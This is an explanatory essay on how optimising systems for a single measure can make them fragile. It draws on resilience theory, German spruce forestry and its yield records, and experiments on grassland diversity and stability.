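# How optimising complex systems for narrow measures can make them fragile

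## What it means to optimise a system for one measure, and to call it fragile

To optimise a system is to adjust it so that a chosen quantity is as high, or as low, as possible. Nineteenth-century German foresters did this with timber, engineers do it with the running cost of a machine, and machine-learning developers do it with a test score. It often works very well, but people in several fields have noticed that a system tuned closely to one number can do well in the conditions its makers had in mind and badly in others. Some of them suspect a common cause: the tuning removes things that do not improve the number but that the system needs when conditions change.

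The ecologist Holling (1973) gave an early version of the idea in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. He thought it at least conceivable that working for a maximum sustained catch of fish, or for a water supply that never fluctuates, might make extinctions more likely. The physicist Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, says more generally that optimising a complex system tends to use up the redundancy that would protect it. He acknowledges that the economic models behind this remark are toy models and that the data contain no "smoking gun".

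### The terms

A system's *goal* is what the people who run and use it want from it, whether or not anyone measures it. For a town's bus company, the goal is roughly that passengers get where they are going without long waits. A *measure* (or metric) is a quantity that someone records and uses to judge or steer the system, such as ticket sales. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Because waiting times are awkward to record, the company may use the share of buses that leave the terminus on time as a proxy.

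*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people push a system, or select it, towards a higher value of the measure. A bus company applies little pressure by reporting punctuality in its annual report, and much more by tying a depot manager's bonus to it. Under enough pressure, drivers may start skipping stops to stay on schedule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target.

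A *disturbance* is a change in conditions that the system has to withstand, such as heavy snow. *Slack* is capacity, stock or time that is not needed in ordinary conditions, such as a spare bus in the yard or four idle minutes at the end of a route. *Variation* can mean differences among a system's parts, such as diesel and electric buses from several makers, or changes in its state over time, such as buses being full at eight and empty at eleven. A system can have plenty of one kind of variation and very little of the other.

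*Practical knowledge*, or metis, is skill and judgement that people gain by doing a task in a particular setting and that written rules capture only in part. One example is a driver's knowledge of which junction floods after rain. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term *legibility* for how easily an outside administrator can see, count and compare what goes on. Identical buses on numbered routes are much more legible than private minibuses that stop when somebody waves.

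*Robustness* means keeping performance steady under a stated set of disturbances, as when buses run on time through rain and roadworks. *Resilience* is the size of disturbance a system can absorb while keeping its basic structure and function, such as the number of drivers who can fall ill before a bus company can no longer run a useful service. *Fragility* is a large loss of function from a small or plausible disturbance, as when one driver's cold cancels the whole evening timetable. A *correlated failure* occurs when many parts fail at once because they share a weakness. For example, if every bus has the same brake valve and that valve freezes at minus ten, the whole fleet can fail on the same cold day.

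### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience needs a more careful definition than the other words, because ecologists have used it for two properties that can move in opposite directions. Holling's example in 1973 was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and the budworm was very rare between them. An outbreak needs mature stands of balsam fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills much of the mature fir but spares most of the spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out. Then the fir grows back and the cycle starts again.

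Populations in the budworm forest swing widely, and those swings keep spruce and birch in it. The same community of species is still there after each outbreak. Holling used "stability" for a quick return to equilibrium with little fluctuation, and "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships. By his definitions, the forest has low stability, which would look disastrous to anyone who wants steady numbers, but enormous resilience.

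Two decades later he changed the labels. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, used one noun for both properties:

- *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium, together with the speed of return to it. It is close to what he had called stability in 1973.
- *Ecological resilience* is the size of disturbance that the system can absorb before it changes character, meaning that different variables and processes take control of it.

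A system can be pictured as a ball in a bowl. The steepness of the sides determines how fast the ball rolls back after a push, and the distance to the rim determines how hard a push it can take before it leaves for another bowl. A small, steep bowl scores well on speed of return, even though a fairly weak push can knock the ball out of it.

The usual mathematics of small fluctuations describes only how fast a system returns to equilibrium. Bouchaud writes the deviation $x$ of some quantity from its equilibrium as $\dot{x} = -\kappa x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise of amplitude $\sigma$. The return time is $1/\kappa$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/2\kappa$, so a system with a weak restoring force $\kappa$ strays further and returns more slowly. But in this equation $x$ tends back to equilibrium from any distance, so fitting it to data from calm years reveals nothing about how far a real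 system can be pushed before it fails to return.

*From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) shows how to measure how far a lake is from tipping out of its clear state. When the water is low in phosphorus, oxygen stays high through the summer and iron in the sediment binds phosphorus. When phosphorus is high, algae bloom, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, and the iron releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The same lake can therefore settle into a clear state or a turbid one, with an unstable tipping level between them. The resilience of the clear state is the gap between its phosphorus level and the tipping level. As farm runoff loads the sediment over the years, that gap can shrink to nothing. The water can stay clear while the gap shrinks, so someone who monitors only clarity could miss the whole decline.

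Definitions of resilience still differ. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, requires both withstanding a shock and recovering from it, while Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, include the ability to reorganise and to learn from disturbance. For studying fragility, the useful definition is the size of disturbance a system can absorb, because a system that recovers quickly from small disturbances may still collapse under a larger one. Resilience can also be undesirable, since, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient.

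### Fragile to what?

A porcelain cup is fragile to a fall but not to boiling water. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of perturbations, and fragile if it doesn't. They count efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, and a highly efficient system may still be fragile to the failure of a component. A claim that a system is fragile therefore can't be checked unless it specifies which property is fragile and to which perturbations.

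Carpenter and colleagues would also specify the time scale. Iron axes probably made early farming societies more resilient for a while, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Eventually they had cleared so much forest that fallow periods could no longer restore the soil, so the axes made those societies less resilient over the longer term.

*From functioning to evolving* (2026), a paper on local energy systems, describes the standard approach to design, in which the engineer fixes the system's structure in advance and so must also decide in advance which measures should hold steady against which uncertainties. Such a design tends to be robust to the disturbances the engineer planned for but fragile to others.

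There is also a formal definition, from Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. Let $x$ be the outcome, $\Omega$ a reference level near the centre of its distribution, and $K$ a lower threshold below which the loss is serious. Let $s$ be the average shortfall below $\Omega$, counting outcomes above $\Omega$ as zero. The part of that shortfall which comes from serious losses is

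$$\xi(K,s)=\int_{-\infty}^{K}(\Omega-x)\,f_s(x)\,dx ,$$

where $f_s$ is the probability density of $x$. Fragility at $K$ is the derivative $\partial \xi/\partial s$, in other words how fast serious losses grow as the downside gets a little wider. A thing can have small expected losses today and a large derivative, and then a modest mistake about how rough the world is turns into a large mistake about the danger.

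The cup counts as fragile because its harm is nonlinear. One fall does more damage than a thousand taps with the same total force. Taleb and Douady make the same point with earthquakes. Close to 8,000 micro-earthquakes happen every day and hurt nobody, while a single earthquake of magnitude six makes the news. Long experience of small disturbances is therefore poor evidence about large ones.

### The argument in four steps

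With the terms in place, the general claim becomes an argument with four premises.

1. The measure leaves out some of what the system needs.
2. Optimising removes what the measure does not reward.
3. Some of what it removes gave protection.
4. Disturbances outside the measured conditions will come.

So the optimised system is more fragile, to those disturbances, than it was before.

Holling describes a case from the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa that illustrates all four. Wild herds grazed these lands in short, intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that withstand grazing and drought and leafier grasses that grow more but suffer in dry years. Ranchers typically replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Under steady grazing, the leafy grasses always outcompete the deep-rooted ones, so the land produces more in the short term, but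 the deep-rooted grasses dwindle, along with the soil and water they held. When drought comes, the land can flip to woody shrubs. A policy of stocking for constant production was enough to deplete the drought-resistant grasses without anyone deciding to remove them.

Each premise can fail, though, and it helps to see how.

Nearly every measure leaves something out, but the omission is often harmless. If what is left out rises and falls with the measure, optimising for the measure improves both.

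A feature can survive any amount of optimisation if removing it gains nothing. Inventories, however, cost money, and Bouchaud describes a supply-chain model he built with three colleagues in which competition keeps pressing firms to cut them. While stocks are a little above a critical level, crises are exponentially rare, so each cut seems safe. Below that level, shortages cascade from firm to firm.

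Whether the lost thing gave protection is often the hardest part to establish beforehand. Another model in Bouchaud's review, of delays in a network of tasks such as trains that wait for one another, shows why:

$$\tau_i(n+1)=\Big[\max_{j}\tau_j(n)-B\Big]^{+}+\epsilon_i .$$

The delay of task $i$ is the largest delay $\tau_j$ among the tasks it depends on, minus a time buffer $B$ (a negative result counts as zero), plus a new delay $\epsilon_i$ of its own. Delays die out when the buffer is above a critical size, but accumulate without bound when it is below. A timetable planner who cuts the buffer a minute at a time can therefore see little harm for years, then a great deal once the buffer falls below the critical size.

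But not all slack protects a system. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) points out that redundancy adds parts and interactions that can go wrong, so a system with more backups can be more prone to ordinary faults. And in Bouchaud's supply-chain model, firms with enough alternative suppliers can escape the fragile regime altogether, which suggests that good design can sometimes make a system efficient without making it fragile.

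The importance of disturbances from outside the measured conditions depends on where the system operates and for how long. Holling granted in 1973 that consistent performance is the right concern for a device that performs specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions. A forest that has to last a century is more likely to face conditions outside such a range.

Even when all four premises hold, they show only that optimising a system makes it more fragile. The optimised system may still be the better choice, as a small calculation shows.

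### Two crops

Crop A yields 10 in an ordinary year and nothing in a blight year, and each year has an independent 5% chance of blight. Crop B yields 8 every year. A farmer who compares them in a ten-year trial has a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of seeing no blight, and will then record A as 25% better. Over thirty years, however, the chance of losing all of crop A at least once is 79% ($1-0.95^{30}$).

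| | Crop A | Crop B |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield per year | 9.5 | 8 |
| Expected thirty-year total, if the farm survives a lost harvest | 285 | 240 |
| Expected thirty-year total, if one lost harvest ends the farm | 149 | 240 |

Crop A has a higher average than crop B, even with blight counted in full, but A is fragile to blight and B is not. A crop can be fragile without having a low average, so even an accurate comparison of averages doesn't measure fragility.

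Which crop is better depends on whether the farmer can recover from a lost harvest. A farmer with savings or insurance should plant A and accept the occasional disaster. If a lost harvest means selling the land, the farmer misses A's good years after the first blight, and B pulls ahead from about the eighth year. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), which applies these ideas from finance to medicine, makes the same distinction. It says that "to do well one must first survive", and that fragility in the far tail of outcomes corresponds to ruin, while local fragility does not necessarily do so.

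Whether crop A leaves the household fragile also depends on how much food it has stored. Suppose the household has a barn and eats 8 a year. With crop A it can store 2 in each good year, so four good years in a row give it enough to cover one blight. The chance that the first four years are all good is 81%.

The farmer also has to guess the 5% chance of blight. If the true chance is 10%, A still has the higher average (9 against 8), but the chance of a total loss within thirty years rises to 96%. A ten-year trial would still have a 35% chance of showing no blight, so a trial without blight is only weak evidence that the true chance is 5% rather than 10%.

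### Three different failures

People who complain about narrow optimisation often mean one of three different problems, all of which the farm example can illustrate. A remedy for one may not help with another.

Suppose the goal is a well-fed household, the measure is tonnes of grain, and A's grain is poor in protein. Then *the measure misses the goal*. The family is poorly fed even in years without blight, and the farmer needs to measure something else, because another twenty years of data on tonnes would not reveal the problem.

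Now suppose tonnes are what the household needs, but the ten trial years happened to be free of blight. The measure is right, but the trial covered too narrow a range of conditions. Changing the measure would be a mistake. A longer trial would help, as would infecting a few plots on purpose.

Finally, suppose every farmer in a district of a hundred farms knows about the blight and chooses A anyway, counting on neighbours for grain in a bad year. If blight strikes farms independently, about five lose their harvest in a typical year, and the rest can easily lend them grain. If it strikes the whole district together, one year in twenty there is no grain to lend. The problem in the second case is that *many systems share one weakness*. Each farm's own record looks the same in both cases, so measuring farms individually, however carefully, won't reveal this weakness.

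Assuming that disturbances are independent can hide the risk that many parts of a system fail together. *From functioning to evolving* notes that designers commonly make this assumption, under which the effect of $n$ disturbances on the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation of yield is about 2.2 for one farm with crop A and 0.22 for the average of a hundred independent farms. If the farms all catch the blight together, it is still 2.2, and a hundred farms are no safer than one.

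Backup equipment can have the same flaw. Alderson and Doyle recount that on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a software fault crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch. Control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. Both were running code left over from Ariane 4 that the rocket did not need at that stage of the flight, so a third identical computer would not have helped.

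## Scientific forestry in Germany: the standard example and its record

The German state forest is a standard example of a system that its managers damaged by optimising it for one number. It owes much of its fame to Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which opens with it. Scott took most of the history from Henry Lowood, a historian of German forest science, and calls the case a parable for how states and large firms simplify whatever they manage. Using it as evidence requires checking it against yield records, where the results are much more mixed than in the parable.

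### From woodland to timber table

Late in the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony noticed that wood was running short. Heavy felling had degraded many of the old oak, beech, hornbeam and linden woods, and a worse shortage would have cut the crown's income and sent peasants into the forests to steal firewood. Foresters rationed timber by dividing a forest into plots and cutting one each year, using eighty plots if the trees took eighty years to grow. But some plots held many more large trees than others, so the income was hard to predict.

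Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees in a sample plot by sending a row of assistants through it with boxes of colour-coded nails, one colour for each of five tree sizes. They tagged every tree with the matching nail. Subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave the number of trees of each size. Foresters could then estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest from that one plot. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained, starting from the volume of a cone. They checked the results on real trees, sometimes by putting the wood in a barrel and measuring how much water filled the remaining space. With the resulting tables, a forester could forecast yields largely from the office.

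The tables left out the leaves that villagers fed to their cattle, the bark they used for tanning, the fruit, the resin and the grazing. The omission did not affect the trees until foresters began to make the woods resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast, became the main crop. Foresters first planted it to revive worn-out mixed woods, but the first crop made so much money that few went back to mixed planting. About three-quarters of the species in the old forests had been broadleaf trees, and conifers largely replaced them.

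The new forests produced timber very well for a long time, since a single rotation (the period from planting to felling) could last eighty years. The wood supply recovered and returns rose. The peasants lost grazing, food and medicines immediately, because nobody had counted those things as yield. In Scott's account, the second crop of conifers later grew worse than the first, reducing the timber that the foresters had set out to increase.

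### Why the second crop might fail

Scott's explanation of the soil damage comes from the German forester Richard Plochmann. Spruce has shallow roots. When foresters planted it on land that had carried broadleaf trees, the first generation could send its roots down the old root channels and draw nutrients from the mild humus left by broadleaf litter. By the second generation the soil had compacted, so the roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients. Spruce needles also rot slowly, so a layer of raw humus had built up. Acids from this layer leached the soil and depleted the small organisms that break litter down, which made the next needles rot even more slowly. If Plochmann was right, the first crop grew so well partly because it used up fertility that the old forest had built up, and the foresters treated that growth as a yield the land could sustain.

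Clearing the undergrowth made this worse, according to Scott. Fallen trunks and standing dead trees get in the way of felling crews, but they house insects, birds and mammals that help to build soil. Without woody debris, the soil became thinner and poorer. A forest of one species and one age also provides an enormous food supply for any insect or fungus that specialises in it, and some of these pests reached epidemic numbers. Scott adds that storms are more likely to bring down large numbers of trees in such stands.

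German foresters were among the first to notice these problems and try to fix them. They put up nest boxes in place of hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after. But they went on planting a single species of conifer, and Scott judges the results mixed.

### The source of the 20–30% figure

Scott puts the loss of production at 20 to 30%. He took the figure from Chris Maser's book *The Redesigned Forest* (1988), and Maser took it from a work that Plochmann published in 1968 with the forestry school of Oregon State University. Plochmann was an insider to forestry. In an interview with the Forest History Society (2022), he mentioned foresters on both sides of his family.

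His claim was narrower than it is usually presented. He wrote that pure spruce stands often drop by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for how well a stand grows timber, over two or three generations. He estimated that such a drop reduces timber production by 20–30%. He called the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact", but in the passage Scott quotes he names no plots and doesn't give the share of stands that declined. Scott did confirm the general pattern with David Smith of Yale, who wrote a standard textbook on growing forests. Even so, the figure is an estimate of the loss in stands that declined, not in the average German forest.

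### How many stands declined

The best-known measurements come from Saxony, where in 1923 the forester Wiedemann reported poor growth and ill health in second- and third-generation spruce at the lower and middle elevations of the state forests. According to Evans's *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, 8% of plantations declined by two quality classes. If a two-class decline reduces the amount of timber by 30%, and the other 92% of plantations lost nothing, the average loss was 2.4%. The true average could well have been higher, since some of the other stands may have declined by one class, but a great many would have had to do so for the average to come near 20%.

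In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans recounts that foresters at various times blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management. He thinks much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. The elevations in Wiedemann's report fit that explanation, because spruce does best with cold winters and short growing seasons. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. By the 1990s young spruce in Saxony and Thuringia was growing more vigorously than comparable stands had 50 or 100 years earlier.

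Evans spent his career on plantations and was chief research officer of the British Forestry Commission, so he had reason to hope plantations would last. But he also collected cases in which yields fell sharply, which help identify the cause. Each stand in the table contains a single species.

| Place and species | Change from one crop to the next | Main explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony, Norway spruce | Two quality classes lower in 8% of plantations | Unsuitable sites |
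| South Australia, radiata pine | Second crop about 30% lower; later crops better than the first | Loss of organic matter, and weeds; foresters corrected both and planted better stock |
| Swaziland, patula pine on granite soils | Little change, then 11% more volume in the third crop | Organic matter left on the site |
| Swaziland, patula pine on gabbro soils | Lower in the second crop, then no significant change | Soil poor in phosphate |
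| Southern China, Chinese fir | About 10% lower, then up to 40% lower again | Removal or burning of debris, and erosion |

The Chinese losses compound to as much as 46% over two replantings, far worse than anything Plochmann described. Yet the pines in Swaziland were also a monoculture, managed as intensively as any, and most of them held their yield over three crops without fertiliser. The Australian pines recovered without anyone mixing in other species. Growing one species repeatedly therefore doesn't have to reduce timber growth. Stripping the ground of litter and branches can do great damage. In one set of measurements under plantations of the tropical tree *Paraserianthes falcataria*, erosion was 0.8 tonnes per hectare a year where litter and undergrowth stayed in place, and 79.8 tonnes where people had removed them.

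In parts of Europe people raked up forest litter, and Evans counts the end of that practice among the reasons why European forests now grow faster. Litter raking, rather than spruce, may therefore have impoverished some of the soil under German spruce. This complicates Scott's contrast between careless administrators and the villagers who used the woods.

The recent growth figures are also hard to interpret. Makkonen-Spiecker and Kotar (1999), in *Growth Trends in European Forests*, report that a survey of areas in twelve European countries found some of the most positive trends in Germany. But more nitrogen in the rain, more carbon dioxide in the air and better trees from nurseries may explain part of that growth. In south-western Sweden, second-generation spruce produced 40% more wood in its first 40 years than the previous generation, and extra nitrogen from the air was probably a major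 reason. The added nitrogen could hide a slow loss of soil fertility. The evidence on second-crop declines is biased in the other direction, because foresters mostly looked for declines where they already suspected them.

### What *Waldsterben* meant

Scott is misleading when he writes that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of this decline. The word became famous around 1980, more than half a century after Wiedemann's report, when the public argument was about air pollution.

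The first warnings that industrial pollution would kill forests over large areas came in about 1980, according to Metzger's *Zwischen "German angst" und ökologischer Modernisierung*, a study of *Waldsterben* as a West German political issue. *Erst stirbt der Wald, dann du* ("First the forest dies, then you"), a history of the same debate, places the "discovery" of *Waldsterben* between 1979 and 1981. In autumn 1981 the weekly news magazine Der Spiegel ran a three-part series on acid rain, available in English as *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981), in which experts warned of a time bomb in the woods. Until 1982 people used "*Waldsterben*" and "acid rain" almost as synonyms.

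Foresters first noticed the damage in southern Germany in the early to mid-1970s, in places with supposedly clean air. Needles in full sunlight turned yellow, mainly in trees short of magnesium, and scientists changed their explanations several times. The mass death of forests never came, and it is still unclear whether clean-air laws prevented it or it was never going to happen. Either way, *Waldsterben* is not evidence about second crops of spruce.

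### What the foresters achieved

Germans had long wanted a steady supply of wood. *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry* (Schmithüsen, 2013) traces the German word for sustainability, *Nachhaltigkeit*, to a 1713 book by Hans Carl von Carlowitz, who wanted people to conserve, grow and use wood so that it would never run out. The German states were among the first in northern Europe to stop losing forest and start gaining it, according to Hölzl and Oosthoek in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*. By the 1980s forest covered about 30% of West Germany. Some 69% of it was conifers, according to Bergen, Behrndt and Pfister in *Germany*, so the planters' woods were still in use generations later. Evans estimates that plantations typically yield two to four times as much timber as natural forest grows.

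Hölzl and Oosthoek warn against the familiar story that reckless villagers ruined the woods and only trained experts could save them. Foresters wrote much of the early history of forestry, and that story justified their profession. Lotz, in *Debating the Future Prospects of Resource Supply*, points out that local people had learned over generations how to keep a constant supply from their own woods. Forest recovery also tended to coincide with industrialisation and the growth of cities, so it can't be credited to forest science alone.

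In many places the foresters of 1790 were replacing woods that people had already overcut, so it is unfair to compare spruce plantations only with untouched old forest. Planting spruce there probably looked sensible to knowledgeable foresters, and it mostly was sensible for the next eighty years.

### A forester who attacked monocultures

Many foresters who cared about yield disliked monocultures. One of them was Henrik Hesselman (1874–1943), a botanist who spent his career at the Swedish Institute of Experimental Forestry and became its director. He wanted Sweden to produce as much wood as possible, and helped create the national forest inventory, which mapped the economic capacity of the country's forests. He would have had every reason to defend single-species stands if he had thought they were the best way to get more timber.

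Instead he thought them irrational. In 1905 he proposed what he called a "fully rational" treatment of Sweden's wooded meadows, which meant mixing trees such as ash, oak, maple, alder and elm and matching each species to the light and soil it needed. After travelling through central Europe in 1921, he complained that "mathematical" foresters cared only about figures and grew lifeless stands with low profits. He praised a rival "biological" school, which began with the soil of the particular site. He argued that beech leaves improved the humus under conifers, and he called pure conifer plantations on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". Late in his career, field trials in the north gave him some support by showing that birch leaves improved the release of usable nitrogen in some of the conifer stands he studied.

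Hesselman was concerned with what would keep a particular soil productive, not simply with protecting nature from industry. He welcomed the planting of trees on Swedish heathland, although he mourned the loss of the heather. He recommended clear-cutting in the boreal parts of Sweden, because he believed that sunlight on the cold ground would stimulate soil bacteria to release nitrogen, but he advised against it elsewhere.

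He was not alone. The biological school had emerged in the German-speaking countries around the 1870s and 1880s, and foresters were already warning in the 1880s that monocultures in German forests led to disease and poor soil. Scott mentions the school's side of the argument in a footnote and says the other side's short-run success made its methods Germany's "export model". The warnings came from people who wanted high yields, which suggests that the problem was a crude model of yield more than the wish for it. A forester who wants the same harvest in 150 years has to consider changes in the soil, which a count of today's trunks leaves out.

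But the wish for higher yields didn't reliably lead foresters to plant mixtures either. As machines and fertilisers spread through Swedish forestry after the Second World War, the industry came to strongly favour monocultures, because uniform stands suited the machines and fertiliser offered another way to keep the soil fertile. From the 1870s, research stations in many European countries had also set up long-term plots to compare pure and mixed stands. The first results disappointed biological foresters and others who hoped that mixing would raise yields. On many sites, pure Norway spruce or Douglas fir produced far more wood than any mixture. Wiedemann, who had reported the Saxon decline, published similar results in 1949. Evans also thinks a mixture may make a stand more stable and less prone to pests, but is unlikely to produce more wood than the species best suited to the site.

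### Spruce since 2018

Growth on a plot is only part of what a forest owner needs, because the trees also have to survive until felling. Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have caused heavy economic losses in German forests and forced owners to replant on a large scale. Norway spruce has been among the forest types worst hit by the recent waves of tree death across Europe.

Monoculture is only one of several overlapping causes in these stands, along with weather and site. Spiecker, in *Growth dynamics in a changing environment*, found that Norway spruce grows more slowly and dies more often when the growing season is hot and dry. Drought affects spruces in mixed woods too. Hotter summers are also more likely to harm a spruce on warm, low ground than one in the mountains, whatever is growing next to it.

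Age matters as well, because a stand that takes longer to reach felling has more years in which to meet a storm or an outbreak. The largest association of forest owners in southern Sweden has recommended felling spruce 10 to 15 years earlier than the usual 60 to 80. Suppose, for simplicity, that a stand has the same chance of destruction every year:

| Chance of destruction each year | Stands that survive 80 years | Stands that survive 65 years |
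|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 72% |
| 1% | 45% | 52% |

Earlier felling helps a little in either row, but if a changing climate doubles the risk, a stand felled at 65 is still less likely to survive than one felled at 80 was before the increase. In simulations of central European spruce, shorter rotations also reduced the damage from wind and bark beetles only to a limited extent, and they helped less as the climate changed.

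Monoculture may still explain how fast damage spreads once it starts. Evans lists reasons to expect pure stands to fare worse. Pests have food in every direction, and infection can pass between trees whose roots and branches touch. But he also cites reviews concluding that most outbreaks result from poor sites or plantation management, and that artificial mixtures are not necessarily more stable than pure stands. To isolate the effect of monoculture, one would compare the death rates of spruces in pure and mixed stands of the same age, on similar ground, through the same drought.

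A mixed wood is also less vulnerable to the loss of one species, however much timber it grows. If beetles kill every spruce in a wood that is half beech, the beeches remain. An owner who chose between stands only by the timber growth measured in the long-term plots would have overlooked this advantage. Forest managers who put timber first still tend to favour conifers such as spruce, for economic reasons. But they now agree with managers who put protection and recreation first that mixed stands with several layers should cope better with extreme weather.

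## Differences among the parts: when diversity protects a system

Mixing beech with spruce helps against bark beetles, but not against a storm that flattens both species equally. How much protection a mixture gives depends on how differently its parts respond to the same event, and can be worked out with a short statistical calculation.

### Correlation sets a floor

Take $n$ fields of equal size whose yields all have the same average and vary from year to year with standard deviation $s$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the yields of any two fields. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when one field's yield gives no clue to the other's. The variance of the average yield is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so

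$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Adding fields shrinks the second term in the bracket but leaves the first alone. However many fields there are, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below $s\sqrt{r}$. If each field has a standard deviation of 20%, the average has these:

| Number of fields | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
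| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 14.2% | 19.0% |

If the correlation between fields is 0.5, going from ten fields to a hundred reduces the fluctuation by about half a percentage point. Keeping ten fields and lowering the correlation to zero reduces it by more than half. Someone who counts varieties without checking how differently they respond can easily overestimate the protection.

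Unequal shares also reduce the protection from diversity. If field $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the total, $\sum w_i^2$ replaces $1/n$ in the formula. A region that grows ten independent crops, with one on 70% of its land and the other nine sharing the rest equally, is only as steady as a region that grows two independent crops in equal shares.

The formula treats the correlation $r$ as fixed, but in practice it depends on the disturbance. Two maize hybrids may respond differently to a dry summer but identically to a new fungus. An estimate of $r$ from ordinary years can therefore be badly wrong in a year with an unusual disturbance.

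### Grasslands in drought

Ecologists call their version of this idea the insurance hypothesis. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, write that having many species gives a better guarantee that some will keep functioning when others fail. In their theory, species that are doing well can also expand into the space of those doing badly, which fixed fields can't do.

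Suppose one grass yields 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while another yields 4 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, each grass averages 6. Planting each on a fixed half of the land yields 7 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one, so the average is still 6 but output varies much less. If the grasses grow together and the better one takes over completely each year, the meadow yields 10 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one, for an average of 9. Real grasses don't replace each other so quickly, but the example shows how diversity could raise average output as well as steady it.

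The best-known early evidence comes from *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (Tilman and Downing, 1994), an 11-year study of grassland plots in Minnesota. The worst drought in 50 years struck in 1987 and 1988. Across more than 200 plots, those with more plant species before the drought lost a smaller share of their growth. Each extra species added less protection in plots that already had many.

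But the plots differed in number of species partly because the researchers had given them different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser. Nitrogen also changes which species grow in a plot, and the grasses that thrive on it may be worse at coping with drought. If so, the plots with few species would have suffered because of which species they had, rather than how many. The effect of diversity remained after Tilman and Downing controlled for such differences statistically, but statistical controls can adjust only for factors that researchers have measured.

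A better test is to sow each plot with a chosen number of species. *Species diversity is associated with productivity and stability*, a textbook account from Macmillan, describes how Tilman and his colleagues did this on 120 cleared plots, using 1 to 24 species in each. Over 11 years that included a serious drought, the plots with more species produced more, and their output varied less from year to year. The US Long Term Ecological Research network described a decade-long experiment at its Cedar Creek site as the first with enough controlled data to settle a 50-year debate about whether diversity stabilises ecosystems.

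Plant diversity does not always protect ecosystems from extreme weather. Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of extreme rainfall events are independent of plant species richness*, found that it gave their experimental grassland no protection from extreme rainfall. Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands*, ran the widest test so far, combining 51 grassland and 24 forest experiments, each with 2 to 23 years of data. Diversity raised plant growth most during extreme drought in dry grasslands. Its effects in forests under extreme drought were limited, and extreme heat produced no comparable pattern in grasslands or forests.

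Sasaki and colleagues also distinguished two ways a mixture can outgrow the average of its species grown alone. In a *complementarity effect*, the species use different resources or help each other, such as by drawing water from different depths. In a *selection effect*, one productive species comes to dominate the plot. Extreme drought strengthened complementarity in the drier grasslands and favoured selection in the moister ones. If a meadow survives drought mainly because it contains one tough grass, that grass alone would do about as well, but the farmer would need to know beforehand which grass to plant.

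### Why more species can also mean less stability

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May reached a result that seems to contradict this. He considered a community in which each population would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if it were alone. He then added random interactions between the species and asked whether the whole community would still return to equilibrium.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, give the result in modern notation. There are $S$ species, any two interact with probability $C$, and the strengths of their effects average zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each population regulates itself with strength $d$. When $S$ is large, the community is almost certain to be stable if

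$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}<d$$

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is larger. With $d=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $C=0.25$, the limit is 100 species. Beyond that, a small disturbance to one population travels through the web of interactions and comes back amplified.

May's criterion for stability requires every population to return to its old level, whereas grassland ecologists mostly measured how steady a plot's total growth was. The total can be steady even when individual species fluctuate a lot, as long as some are up when others are down. So a diverse meadow could fail May's test and still feed the same number of cattle every year.

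His communities were also random, unlike real ones. Allesina and Tang found that links between predators and prey tend to stabilise a community, while competition and mutual benefit tend to destabilise it. Predator–prey webs of any size can be stable if each pair is tightly coupled. Yet when they gave such webs a realistic food-web structure, stability became less likely, which counts against the idea that nature's arrangement alone explains stability.

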